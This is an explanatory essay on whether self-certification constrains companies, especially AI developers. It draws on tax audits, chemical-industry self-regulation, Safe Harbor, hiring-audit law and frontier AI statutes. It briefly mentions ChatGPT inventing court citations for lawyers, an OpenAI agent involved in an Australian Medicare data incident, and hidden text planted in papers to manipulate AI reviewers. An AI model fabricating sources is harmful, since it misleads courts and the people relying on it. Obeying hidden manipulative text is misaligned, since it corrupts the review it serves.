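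But bad practices can spread the same way. Many companies based their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding new reports or goals.

The most serious weakness of voluntary commitments is probably that competition can lead companies to break them. Suppose a company has promised to hold back a new model until its safeguards are ready. If no competitor is close, waiting would hurt the company less than the loss of reputation from breaking its promise, so it waits. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, waiting would hurt it more, so it breaks the promise or rewrites it. The promise therefore fails when companies are racing, which is when they are most likely to cut corners.

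Every company in this example might prefer that they all wait, yet each will release its model if it expects another to do so. A promise to wait only if the others do would be easier to keep, but each company would need a way to check on its competitors. A law that applied to all of them would put a company that waits at less of a disadvantage. In the terms used earlier, it would lower b, the gain from breaking the promise, and add a penalty.

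This argument supports Anthropic's explanation for its rewrite, but it also suggests that the original promise was unrealistic from the start, since competition was foreseeable in 2023. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic sees collective action as the main problem, it should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

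### How a company's promise differs from a person's

A reviewer who accepts a no-AI policy makes the promise, is tempted to break it and knows whether they did. In a company, these roles usually fall to different people.

Many of the people who spoke for companies when the Seoul commitments came out were lawyers or heads of policy. They included Google DeepMind's general counsel and OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, whose jobs don't normally include training models or deciding when to release them. The people who make those decisions may have joined the company later. If people keep promises because they dislike breaking their own word, as Vanberg argued, a manager who inherits a promise has less reason to feel bound by it.

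The person who signs may also not know the facts. OpenAI seems to have taken weeks to learn what its agent had done in Australia, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds it had set. An executive can therefore sign a false statement in good faith, even when an engineer who doesn't have to sign knows that it's false. In 2024, an OpenAI whistleblower told The Washington Post that the company had "basically failed at the process" when it tested GPT-4o for safety, rushing the tests into a week and planning the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

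A company can partly solve this problem by making it easier for information to reach the people who sign. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible violations of its policy, and a third party reviews each year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

Finally, a reviewer who keeps a no-AI promise gives up some of their own free time, but when a company delays a model, its investors and staff lose money, and the employee who insisted on the delay has to face them. Experiments have found that commitment to other people tends to make people less honest, so loyalty to colleagues may work against a promise to the public. Much of the harm from a broken promise also falls on outsiders. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government had to close its portal and move the data to more secure systems.

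Companies do leave more evidence than individuals, because many employees know what happened and any of them might talk. Companies can also publish a record of how their promises have changed. Anthropic's website lists nine versions of its policy since 2023, most with the edits marked, so anyone can see which promises it has weakened and when.

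## When does self-certification by companies produce accurate statements?

Self-certification tends to be accurate when someone else has a record of the same facts and checks the company's statement against it. Without that check, false statements can last for years, even when anyone could disprove them in minutes. Some companies also make true statements that tell outsiders very little. The clearest evidence of a second record's effect comes from individual taxpayers.

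### Income that someone else has already reported

In Denmark, employers, banks and other institutions report most people's income to the tax authority. The authority relies on taxpayers themselves to report other income, such as many earnings from self-employment. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied over 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the others.

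According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party reported and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2%, but the other 5% of income accounted for nearly nine tenths of the evasion.

Taxpayers report both kinds of income on the same return, so a declaration of honesty on the form could hardly explain the gap, but the chance of detection could. If someone understates a salary, the tax authority can find the mismatch with the employer's figure without visiting anybody. The probability of detection, p, is therefore close to 1 for salaries, and even a modest penalty will deter most people. A signature may raise the lying cost or the penalty, but unlike a second record, it doesn't help anyone find lies or honest mistakes.

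People weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of income, so those with a lot of self-reported income may be less scrupulous than employees or have more complicated finances. But the randomised parts of the experiment also suggest that detection matters. People who were audited declared more self-reported income the next year than people who weren't, the opposite of the bomb crater effect in laboratory tax games. Kleven and colleagues also found that letters threatening an audit raised self-reported income, and raised it more when they stated a higher chance of one. The threat on Guatemala's tax website, which didn't reliably change what people declared, didn't state the chance of an audit.

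*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes Denmark's low tax evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance. Danish taxpayers may still have scruples, since they seem to have declared well over half of the income that nobody else reported. But some of them presumably feared an audit, and auditors may have missed some undeclared income.

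A second record helps only if the person who supplies it has no reason to join in the lie. Employers usually want to report wages because deducting them lowers their own tax. But an employer and a worker can evade this check by agreeing on cash payments.

AI developers are more like self-employed people than salaried workers. A cloud provider may know how much computing power a developer rented, but usually only the developer has full records of what its safety tests found or what its models did inside the company.

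### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and over 100 management practices, and each member's chief executive signed an annual self-assessment of the company's progress.

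No outsider had to verify these assessments. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so when King and Lenox (2000) examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox could check members' performance because US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They used data for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. To compare large and small plants fairly, they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

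Members were dirtier than non-members on this measure, and they didn't improve any faster. In the main analysis they improved more slowly. Other companies improved faster after the program began, while members continued to improve at about their previous pace.

The evidence that the program did harm is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies had joined or left. The EPA's data came from the factories themselves, so members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others. But the results don't support the claim that the program reduced members' pollution.

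This doesn't show that any chief executive signed a false statement. The program told companies which management practices to adopt and let them choose their own targets. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this by using less office paper. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions also fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully have reported progress they would have made anyway.

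AI safety frameworks have the same weakness, because developers usually set their own thresholds and choose their own safeguards. AI companies also have a similar reason to promise good behavior together, since an accident at one could damage the others' reputations. But a study like this one would be much harder to carry out for AI, because there is no measure of how dangerous a model is comparable to the common list of substances, measured in pounds, that outsiders could use to compare chemical plants.

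The chemical industry later added outside checks. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes the industry's reply to the research, in which it mentioned a new management system and a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal government report that credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

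### Selection and treatment

Companies that certify themselves can differ from other companies because certifying changed them (treatment) or because they were different to begin with (selection). Let M be the members' average pollution, N the non-members' average, and M₀ what the members would have averaged if they had never joined. Then

M − N = (M − M₀) + (M₀ − N)

The first bracket is the treatment effect and the second is selection. Suppose members release 12 units each and non-members release 10, but members would have released 15 without the program. The program cut each member's pollution by 3 units, and it looks useless next to non-members only because dirtier companies joined.

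Selection can also make a program look better than it is, as it may have with the first companies to sign the White House AI commitments.

Researchers can't observe M₀, but they can estimate it from how members behaved before joining or by comparing members' progress with that of similar companies outside the program. King and Lenox's data included three years before the program began, so their finding that members progressed at roughly the same pace as before is more informative than a single comparison of members' and nonmembers' pollution.

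A program without checks can attract poor performers because they have more to gain from looking respectable. In the invented example below, a membership badge reduces public pressure on a company. The membership fee is 3, and meeting the standard costs the cleaner company another 1 and the dirtier one another 8.

| | Cleaner company | Dirtier company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the badge if nobody checks | 2 | 6 |
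| Cost if nobody checks (the fee) | 3 | 3 |
| Joins? | No | Yes |
| Value of the badge if someone checks | 6 | 6 |
| Cost if someone checks (the fee and the standard) | 4 | 11 |
| Joins? | Yes | No |

Without checks, the cleaner company stays out because it would be paying for a badge it hardly needs. Checks make the badge too expensive for the dirtier company. They also make the badge more valuable to the cleaner company, because the public can now rely on it.

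Real companies have other reasons to join. King and Lenox found that chemical companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, were better known, or specialised in chemicals, presumably because the industry's bad reputation harmed them more.

King and Lenox interpret the high share of dirty companies in Responsible Care as a sign of opportunism, but their data give this only limited support. The trade association required all its existing members to take part, so many of the dirty companies hadn't chosen the program. King and Lenox also found no evidence that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. The high share may largely reflect who already belonged to the association.

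### False claims of Safe Harbor membership

From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union by joining a scheme called Safe Harbor. A company certified that it followed seven privacy principles, and the US Department of Commerce added it to a public list. A 2001 study found low compliance and no evidence of significant government oversight, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities*.

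Galexia, a consulting company, checked every entry on the Safe Harbor list for *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) and found that only 1,109 of the 1,597 were current members. Of those members, 348 (31%) met the basic requirements of the one principle Galexia tested, which covered enforcement and complaints. Many of the others had no public privacy policy, had one that didn't mention Safe Harbor, or named no independent body to handle disputes.

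Another 206 organisations falsely said on their websites that they were members, which anyone could have discovered by checking the list. Chris Connolly, a privacy advocate who worked on the research, told the European Parliament in 2013 that the number had kept rising. *EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2013) gives counts of 208 for 2008, 331 for 2010 and 427 for 2013. The scheme had grown too, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that companies had become less honest. Connolly estimated that one in seven public claims of membership was false and that this share had been about the same for years.

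Some of these claims were probably true when the companies first made them, since many organisations on the list had failed to renew their certification. A company that lets its membership lapse and forgets to update its website makes a false statement without anyone deciding to lie. An expiry date on the declaration, or a link from the company's page to a public list, would make this kind of error easier to spot.

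Companies also had little reason to correct false claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforced the scheme, acted against six organisations in 2009 but imposed no sanctions. Connolly says that giving the authorities lists of false claims made little difference. Companies did improve on some basic, visible requirements. By 2013, over 90% of members had a public privacy policy, but more than 30% still didn't say who would handle a dispute.

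Private certifiers didn't stop companies from falsely claiming membership. In 2008, certifiers wrongly vouched for 36 of the 206 false claimants. In 2013, more than a quarter of false claimants had a link with a private certification scheme. An outside seal provides independent evidence only if the certifier has checked the facts.

The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, mainly because of US government surveillance. Its successors, Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework, have also relied on self-certification.

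Safe Harbor is a good comparison for simple claims about AI, such as that a company has published a safety framework. Watchdogs can check those claims more easily than Galexia could check over a thousand companies, because there are only a few leading AI developers and journalists follow them closely. Safe Harbor is a poorer comparison for claims about what happens inside a company. Galexia didn't test whether members protected people's data, which would have been much harder than reading their websites.

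### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates (Department of Consumer and Worker Protection [DCWP], *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

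The audit compares how often applicants of different sexes and racial groups succeed. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring process disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

Even when the law requires an independent audit, it relies on the employer's own judgment of whether the requirement applies. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, be the most important factor, or override other conclusions. An employer can conclude that its recruiters treat a score as one factor among many and skip the audit, and outsiders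 can't see how much weight recruiters give the score.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits they could find, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

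That gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because some tracking software doesn't score applicants and some companies may not use a covered tool in New York. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier work by Wright and colleagues, who called this problem "null compliance" because employers have so much discretion that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. Readers face the same difficulty when a research paper has no AI disclosure.

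The published audits may also give too favorable a picture. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios in 13 audit reports were above 0.8. Perhaps the tools treat most groups similarly, but employers with worse results also had an incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them. The available data can't separate these explanations.

Even a correctly calculated ratio can mislead if applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose, in the example above, that another 25 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The women's true success rate would be 40 out of 125, or 32%, and the true ratio would be 0.64, but the audit would still report 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no ratios below the 0.8 threshold, but when they allowed for missing data, many tools could fall below it.

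Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law's rules let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool.

The city did little to find employers that stayed silent. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased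 risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's press release, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says that the department particularly struggled to find violations when employers didn't disclose their AI use or post an audit. Job applicants often didn't know a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain.

The DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has become more aggressive under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and has more money and staff. These changes should raise the risk for employers that break the law, but the department still needs a way to learn which employers use a covered tool.

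AI developers have similar discretion when a safety rule applies only above a certain level of capability, because they run the tests and decide whether their models have reached that level. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether its own models had.

### Attestations about secure software

After hackers compromised software from SolarWinds in 2020, the Biden administration required federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producers of certain software before using it. The producers had to confirm that they followed secure development practices. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the standard form as an attempt to secure the government's software supply chain.

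The Trump administration ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Russell Vought (2026) called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies can still choose to use the form.

Vought gave no figures on how many attestations were false, so the decision is evidence that the government found the system unsatisfactory, but not that software companies lied. A false attestation might have brought legal penalties, but only if someone discovered that the company hadn't followed the practices it described.

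The same memo lets agencies write contracts that require a producer to list its software's components on request. Such a list is easier to test than a general statement about development practices, because a specialist can often compare it with the software itself. But it provides less information about how carefully the company works. An AI developer could likewise give outsiders accurate technical details about a model without showing how it decided that the model was safe.

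### Why some self-policing works better

Nuclear power is the best-known success of industry self-regulation. The US industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sets standards and assesses plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had help from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that can close plants. The institute twice showed its assessments to the NRC, which then carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

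The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company lost less by spending money on safety. Since all these conditions occurred together, one successful case can't show how much each contributed.

Research on American environmental law provides broader evidence that regulators matter. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, which suggests that promises are least reliable from the companies that most need to change.

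Short and Toffel found that facilities followed through on their commitments more often when they made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, which complicates the case for penalties. Perhaps a threat makes managers treat self-policing as a way to satisfy the regulator instead of something they believe in. Facilities that volunteer without being threatened may also have been more willing to comply in the first place. In either case, regular inspections seem more useful than forcing a reluctant company to sign a promise. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace conventional enforcement.

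Customers can sometimes help hold companies to their commitments. Connolly found that cloud-computing companies complied with Safe Harbor fairly well, although the scheme's record was generally poor. Connolly noted that these companies often had direct contracts with their clients as well as a general privacy policy, but didn't test whether the contracts caused the better compliance.

Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that companies in China with certificates for international management standards varied in how fully they complied with those standards. Their compliance depended partly on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and whether they expected customers to punish violations.

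Business customers could put similar pressure on AI developers, since they can demand test results or refuse to buy a model. But they will mostly check for problems that affect them. A bank, for example, may care much more about whether a model leaks its data than about whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

King lists outside pressure, impartial checks and forums for changing the rules among the things that make industry programs work, according to the Tuck School of Business. Such forums are especially relevant to AI, where developers still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities. A fixed standard would soon be outdated, and revising it with outsiders present would make it harder for a company to drop an inconvenient requirement.

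Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few leading companies, but unlike nuclear operators, those companies compete intensely. An NRC inspector can visit a plant and check it against an established standard, whereas an inspector at an AI company would have to rely heavily on the developer's records and might still have no agreed test of whether its safety claim was true.

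## What would make an AI declaration costly to falsify?

Signing a false declaration is risky when someone can prove it false and penalize the signer. Few current AI rules provide for both. Laws passed in California and New York let the state fine large AI developers for false statements about safety, but neither law requires an outsider to check those statements. Someone who falsely denies using AI in a story or a paper may leave no evidence, in which case a bigger penalty doesn't help.

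### Six conditions and the evidence for them

| Condition | Main evidence | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| The statement names a specific, checkable act | The most effective of 21 oaths named the exact behavior, but copying doubled after a German exam declaration that also named the forbidden acts | Experimental, mixed |
| An identified person makes it | In a laboratory game, people kept their own promises more often than promises somebody else had made | Experimental for individuals, theoretical for companies |
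| Everyone has to answer | Papers without an AI disclosure almost vanished once ICLR made the section compulsory, but medical journals that asked got few disclosures | Observational, mixed |
| Someone can check the answer | Danish taxpayers declared more income after an audit or a letter threatening one | Experimental |
| A false answer carries a penalty | Warnings roughly halved cheating in online exams and a paid survey, but a threat on Guatemala's tax website had no measurable effect | Experimental, mixed |
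| An honest answer goes unpunished | People who disclose AI use lose some of other people's trust | Experimental for the loss of trust, theoretical for the benefit of preventing it |

None of these experiments involved AI developers or novelists, so applying their results to AI rules takes some guesswork. The evidence is strongest for checking declarations, and a penalty is useless without checks. Even without checks, precise wording and a compulsory question can do some good by appealing to people's conscience.

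A statement can be specific without being checkable. "No AI system wrote any sentence of this story" leaves a dishonest writer little room for excuses, but an organiser may have no way to test it. "I have kept my drafts and will show them to the judges if asked" is much easier to test, because the judges can ask for the drafts and see whether the writer produces them.

Naming the signer may do little to make that person feel more bound to be honest. In the Lyon experiment, a private oath worked about as well when the researchers couldn't connect a lie to a name as when they could. But investigators can question a named signer, and someone who signs for a company has a reason to ask the engineers for evidence first. Some rules spread responsibility more widely. ICML may reject all of an author's submissions over hidden text meant to manipulate an AI reviewer, whether or not every author knew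 about it. That encourages co-authors to check each other's work, but it also punishes some who did nothing wrong.

A no-AI declaration inevitably penalises entrants who admit to using AI, because admitting it puts them out of the competition. Organisers can soften the penalty and reduce the incentive to lie by letting these entrants withdraw quietly or enter a separate category.

### What an audit has to prove

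Suppose a false declaration gains the signer 1,000 and the lying cost is 100. In the model used earlier, the expected sanction then has to be more than 900 to deter the lie. That requires a chance of detection above 18% (900/5,000) if the penalty is 5,000, or above 4.5% if it is 20,000.

The chance of detecting a false declaration is the share of declarations audited multiplied by the chance that an audit of a false declaration proves it false. Heavy penalties may therefore not replace checking as cheaply as they seem to. The table shows how many declarations the organiser would have to audit.

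| Chance that an audit proves a lie | Audits needed, penalty of 5,000 | Audits needed, penalty of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 36% | 9% |
| 10% | Impossible (180%) | 45% |
| 0% | Impossible | Impossible |

The situation of a tax inspector who has an employer's payroll records is close to the top row, while that of an editor trying to show that a chatbot rewrote a polished paragraph is near the bottom.

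The editor could accept weaker evidence, such as a detector's score, but then some honest people will pay the penalty too. Let a be the share of declarations the organiser audits, d the chance that an audit flags a false one, e the chance that it flags an honest one, and S the penalty. A writer who is deciding whether to work unaided or to use AI and lie about it risks the penalty either way. The lie adds only the difference, so deterrence requires

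aS(d − e) > 900

The detector in the earlier story-competition example catches 70% of AI entries and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. With a penalty of 5,000, the organiser has to audit about 28% of entries and will wrongly punish about 14 of every 1,000 honest entrants. With a penalty of 20,000, the organiser has to audit only about 7% and will wrongly punish three or four, but each of them loses four times as much. An honest entrant's expected loss is about 69 in both cases, so the higher penalty only concentrates the wrongful losses on fewer people.

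If the detector flags AI text and human text equally often, d − e is zero and no penalty deters anyone, because writing without AI doesn't lower the chance of being penalized.

### How current rules measure up

The table applies the six conditions to the EU's labelling duty for AI-generated text, three American state laws on frontier AI, and the certificates that some courts have required from lawyers.

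| Condition | EU label on AI text | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 | Lawyers' certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, checkable act | Partly, since human review removes the duty | Partly, since developers set their own thresholds | Partly, for the same reason | Yes for citations, hardly for AI use |
| Identified person | The publisher | The company, without a named signer | The lead auditor signs the audit | The lawyer |
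| Everyone has to answer | No | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough | Yes, where a court asks |
| Someone can check | Seldom without the publisher's records | Mostly people inside the company | An outside auditor | Judges and opponents can check citations |
| Penalty for falsity | Large fines | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines and professional discipline |
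| Honest answers unpunished | No protection from readers' distrust | No, admitting a breach can bring a fine | No, for the same reason | Mostly, if the court permits AI |

### Europe's labelling duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not this article, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks on its output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave those with systems already on the market until 2 December to do so.

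The organisations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission, the duty for text covers only publications "without human review or editorial control". A newspaper whose editor reviews a chatbot's article can therefore publish it without a label. Readers who see no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, an editor reviewed what an AI wrote, or the publisher broke the law. To prove a violation, an investigator would have to show both that AI generated the text and that nobody reviewed it, and the publisher holds most of the evidence of both.

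The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) date from 20 July, 13 days before the duties began. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* reports that they exempt standard editing, such as correcting spelling and grammar. This spares publishers many pointless labels, but it leaves the line between correcting and rewriting unclear, a problem journals also face. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

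According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), companies can meet the legal duties by following a voluntary code that sets out the practical details. The Commission says a senior executive with authority to bind the company should sign the code, so the promise comes from an identified person. Its examples of companies that have committed to the part on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

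The code also changes enforcement, which for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code (European Commission, *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026). That could help, because an inspector can test a described marking method more easily than a general duty. But regulators sometimes reward the signature itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories to an earlier EU code for general-purpose AI models could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Such leniency makes sense if the code makes violations easier to find, but otherwise it lowers the expected penalty in exchange for a promise.

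The AI Act handles silence better in its rules for high-risk systems, which will start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A provider that concludes its system isn't high-risk because it meets certain conditions still has to register the system and document its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see. Under New York City's hiring-algorithm law, an employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

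### California, New York and Illinois

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin (2025), and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. Most duties under both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state can fine such a developer for breaking its own published safety framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows the framework.

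The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, as does New York's law. This protects an executive whose staff gave a wrong answer to a sensible question, but it may not protect one who avoided asking, since that would hardly be reasonable.

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 18 hours' revenue. If a false statement let a developer launch a product early and earn an extra $10 million, one such fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. California cut its maximum from $10 million during drafting, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for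 later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A scandal could still cost a developer far more than the fine.

The laws also give developers a reason not to admit violations. Suppose a developer in California breaks its framework, and a court imposes the maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If the developer admits the breach, it pays $1 million. If it denies the breach, it pays nothing unless someone finds out, and then it pays $2 million because the false statement is a second violation. On fines alone, denial costs less on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so the state could treat a confession leniently, but the law doesn't guarantee this.

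Developers can also change their promises if they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. They can redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full versions for five years. An investigator can therefore compare a public statement with the unredacted record, which is valuable if the state has enough staff to do so.

New York is only starting to build that capacity. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

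Large developers will also have to register before they can operate frontier models in New York. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a disclosure statement naming the company's major owners and three contacts, and allows a fine of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file the statement or correct false information in it. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed, so a company's absence will be visible. But the statement mainly identifies the developer, and a correct one is not evidence that the developer's models are safe.

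From 2028, an Illinois act will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act was signed on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a significant new requirement that California and New York don't have.

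An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains rules meant to keep the auditor honest. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy.

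The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for the same contract next year. An auditor who checks compliance mainly tests whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass. There may also be too few competent auditors. The final version of California's law left out annual audits, which an earlier draft had included but delayed until 2030 to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" time to grow.

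### Lawyers' certificates

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a federal judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Some American judges then began requiring certificates about AI use. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check any AI-drafted text against traditional legal sources.

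A lawyer's certification that they checked every citation is much easier to enforce than a certification that they didn't use AI. A judge can look up a citation in minutes, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do so. If the case doesn't exist, the lawyer plainly didn't check it. But a lawyer who falsely certifies that no AI drafted a brief, and verifies every case in it, will probably never be caught.

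Critics object that the certificates add little, because lawyers already vouch for the legal claims in a court filing when they sign it. The New York judge fined the two lawyers even though they had not filed an AI certificate. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a certificate for all its cases in 2023 and dropped the idea in 2024. A certificate might still remind lawyers to check their claims, but legally it mostly duplicates an older rule.

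ICLR similarly forbids false claims and fabricated data whether or not an author used an LLM, and treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics. Rules like these punish a harm that anyone can verify instead of policing AI use. This approach suits courts and conferences better than literary prizes, where the objection is to AI use itself.

### When a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

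A company that has no duty to describe its safety practices can still break the law by describing them falsely. In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive claims to consumers. In 2025 it alleged that Workado, which sold AI-detection software, had advertised 98% accuracy when testing showed 53% on general text. Workado agreed to an order that requires evidence for such claims.

Securities law protects investors from false claims about AI. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, of claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. The firms paid a combined $400,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can also be a crime, which is one reason an attestation to the government carries more risk than a blog post.

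Larger cases against AI developers are still at an early stage. The FTC confirmed in October that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not announced a finding against either company in this investigation.

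The same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", as Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports. These suits directly test whether a company can be held liable for its statements about safety. California's suit in November, however, mainly alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, and a company could lose a case like that without having said anything false.

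New York has also strengthened this kind of claim. According to BillTrack50, its FAIR Business Practices Act lets the attorney general pursue unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that broader benefits don't outweigh. The state could use that standard against a company that kept quiet about a danger.

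These laws work best against precise statements about what a company is doing or has done. "We tested this model for biological risks before release" is either true or false, whereas "we take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove. A broken promise about the future is harder to punish than a false report, because the company can argue that it meant to keep the promise but circumstances changed. Enforcement may therefore lead companies to make vaguer promises. California's and New York's laws partly prevent this by specifying what a framework has to cover.

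### Alternatives to trusting the signer

An organiser can ask for evidence of how someone worked instead of relying on a declaration. Drafts and version histories take little effort to collect if only finalists have to provide them, but they are more useful for supporting an innocent person's account than for proving guilt. Someone can fake them by slowly retyping a chatbot's text into a document or having an AI agent produce a plausible series of drafts. A missing history proves little, since some people write by hand or delete old files. Drafts may also contain private notes or the names of confidential sources. An organiser could reduce these problems by announcing the requirement before people start work, letting them remove private material, and accepting an interview about the work when no drafts exist.

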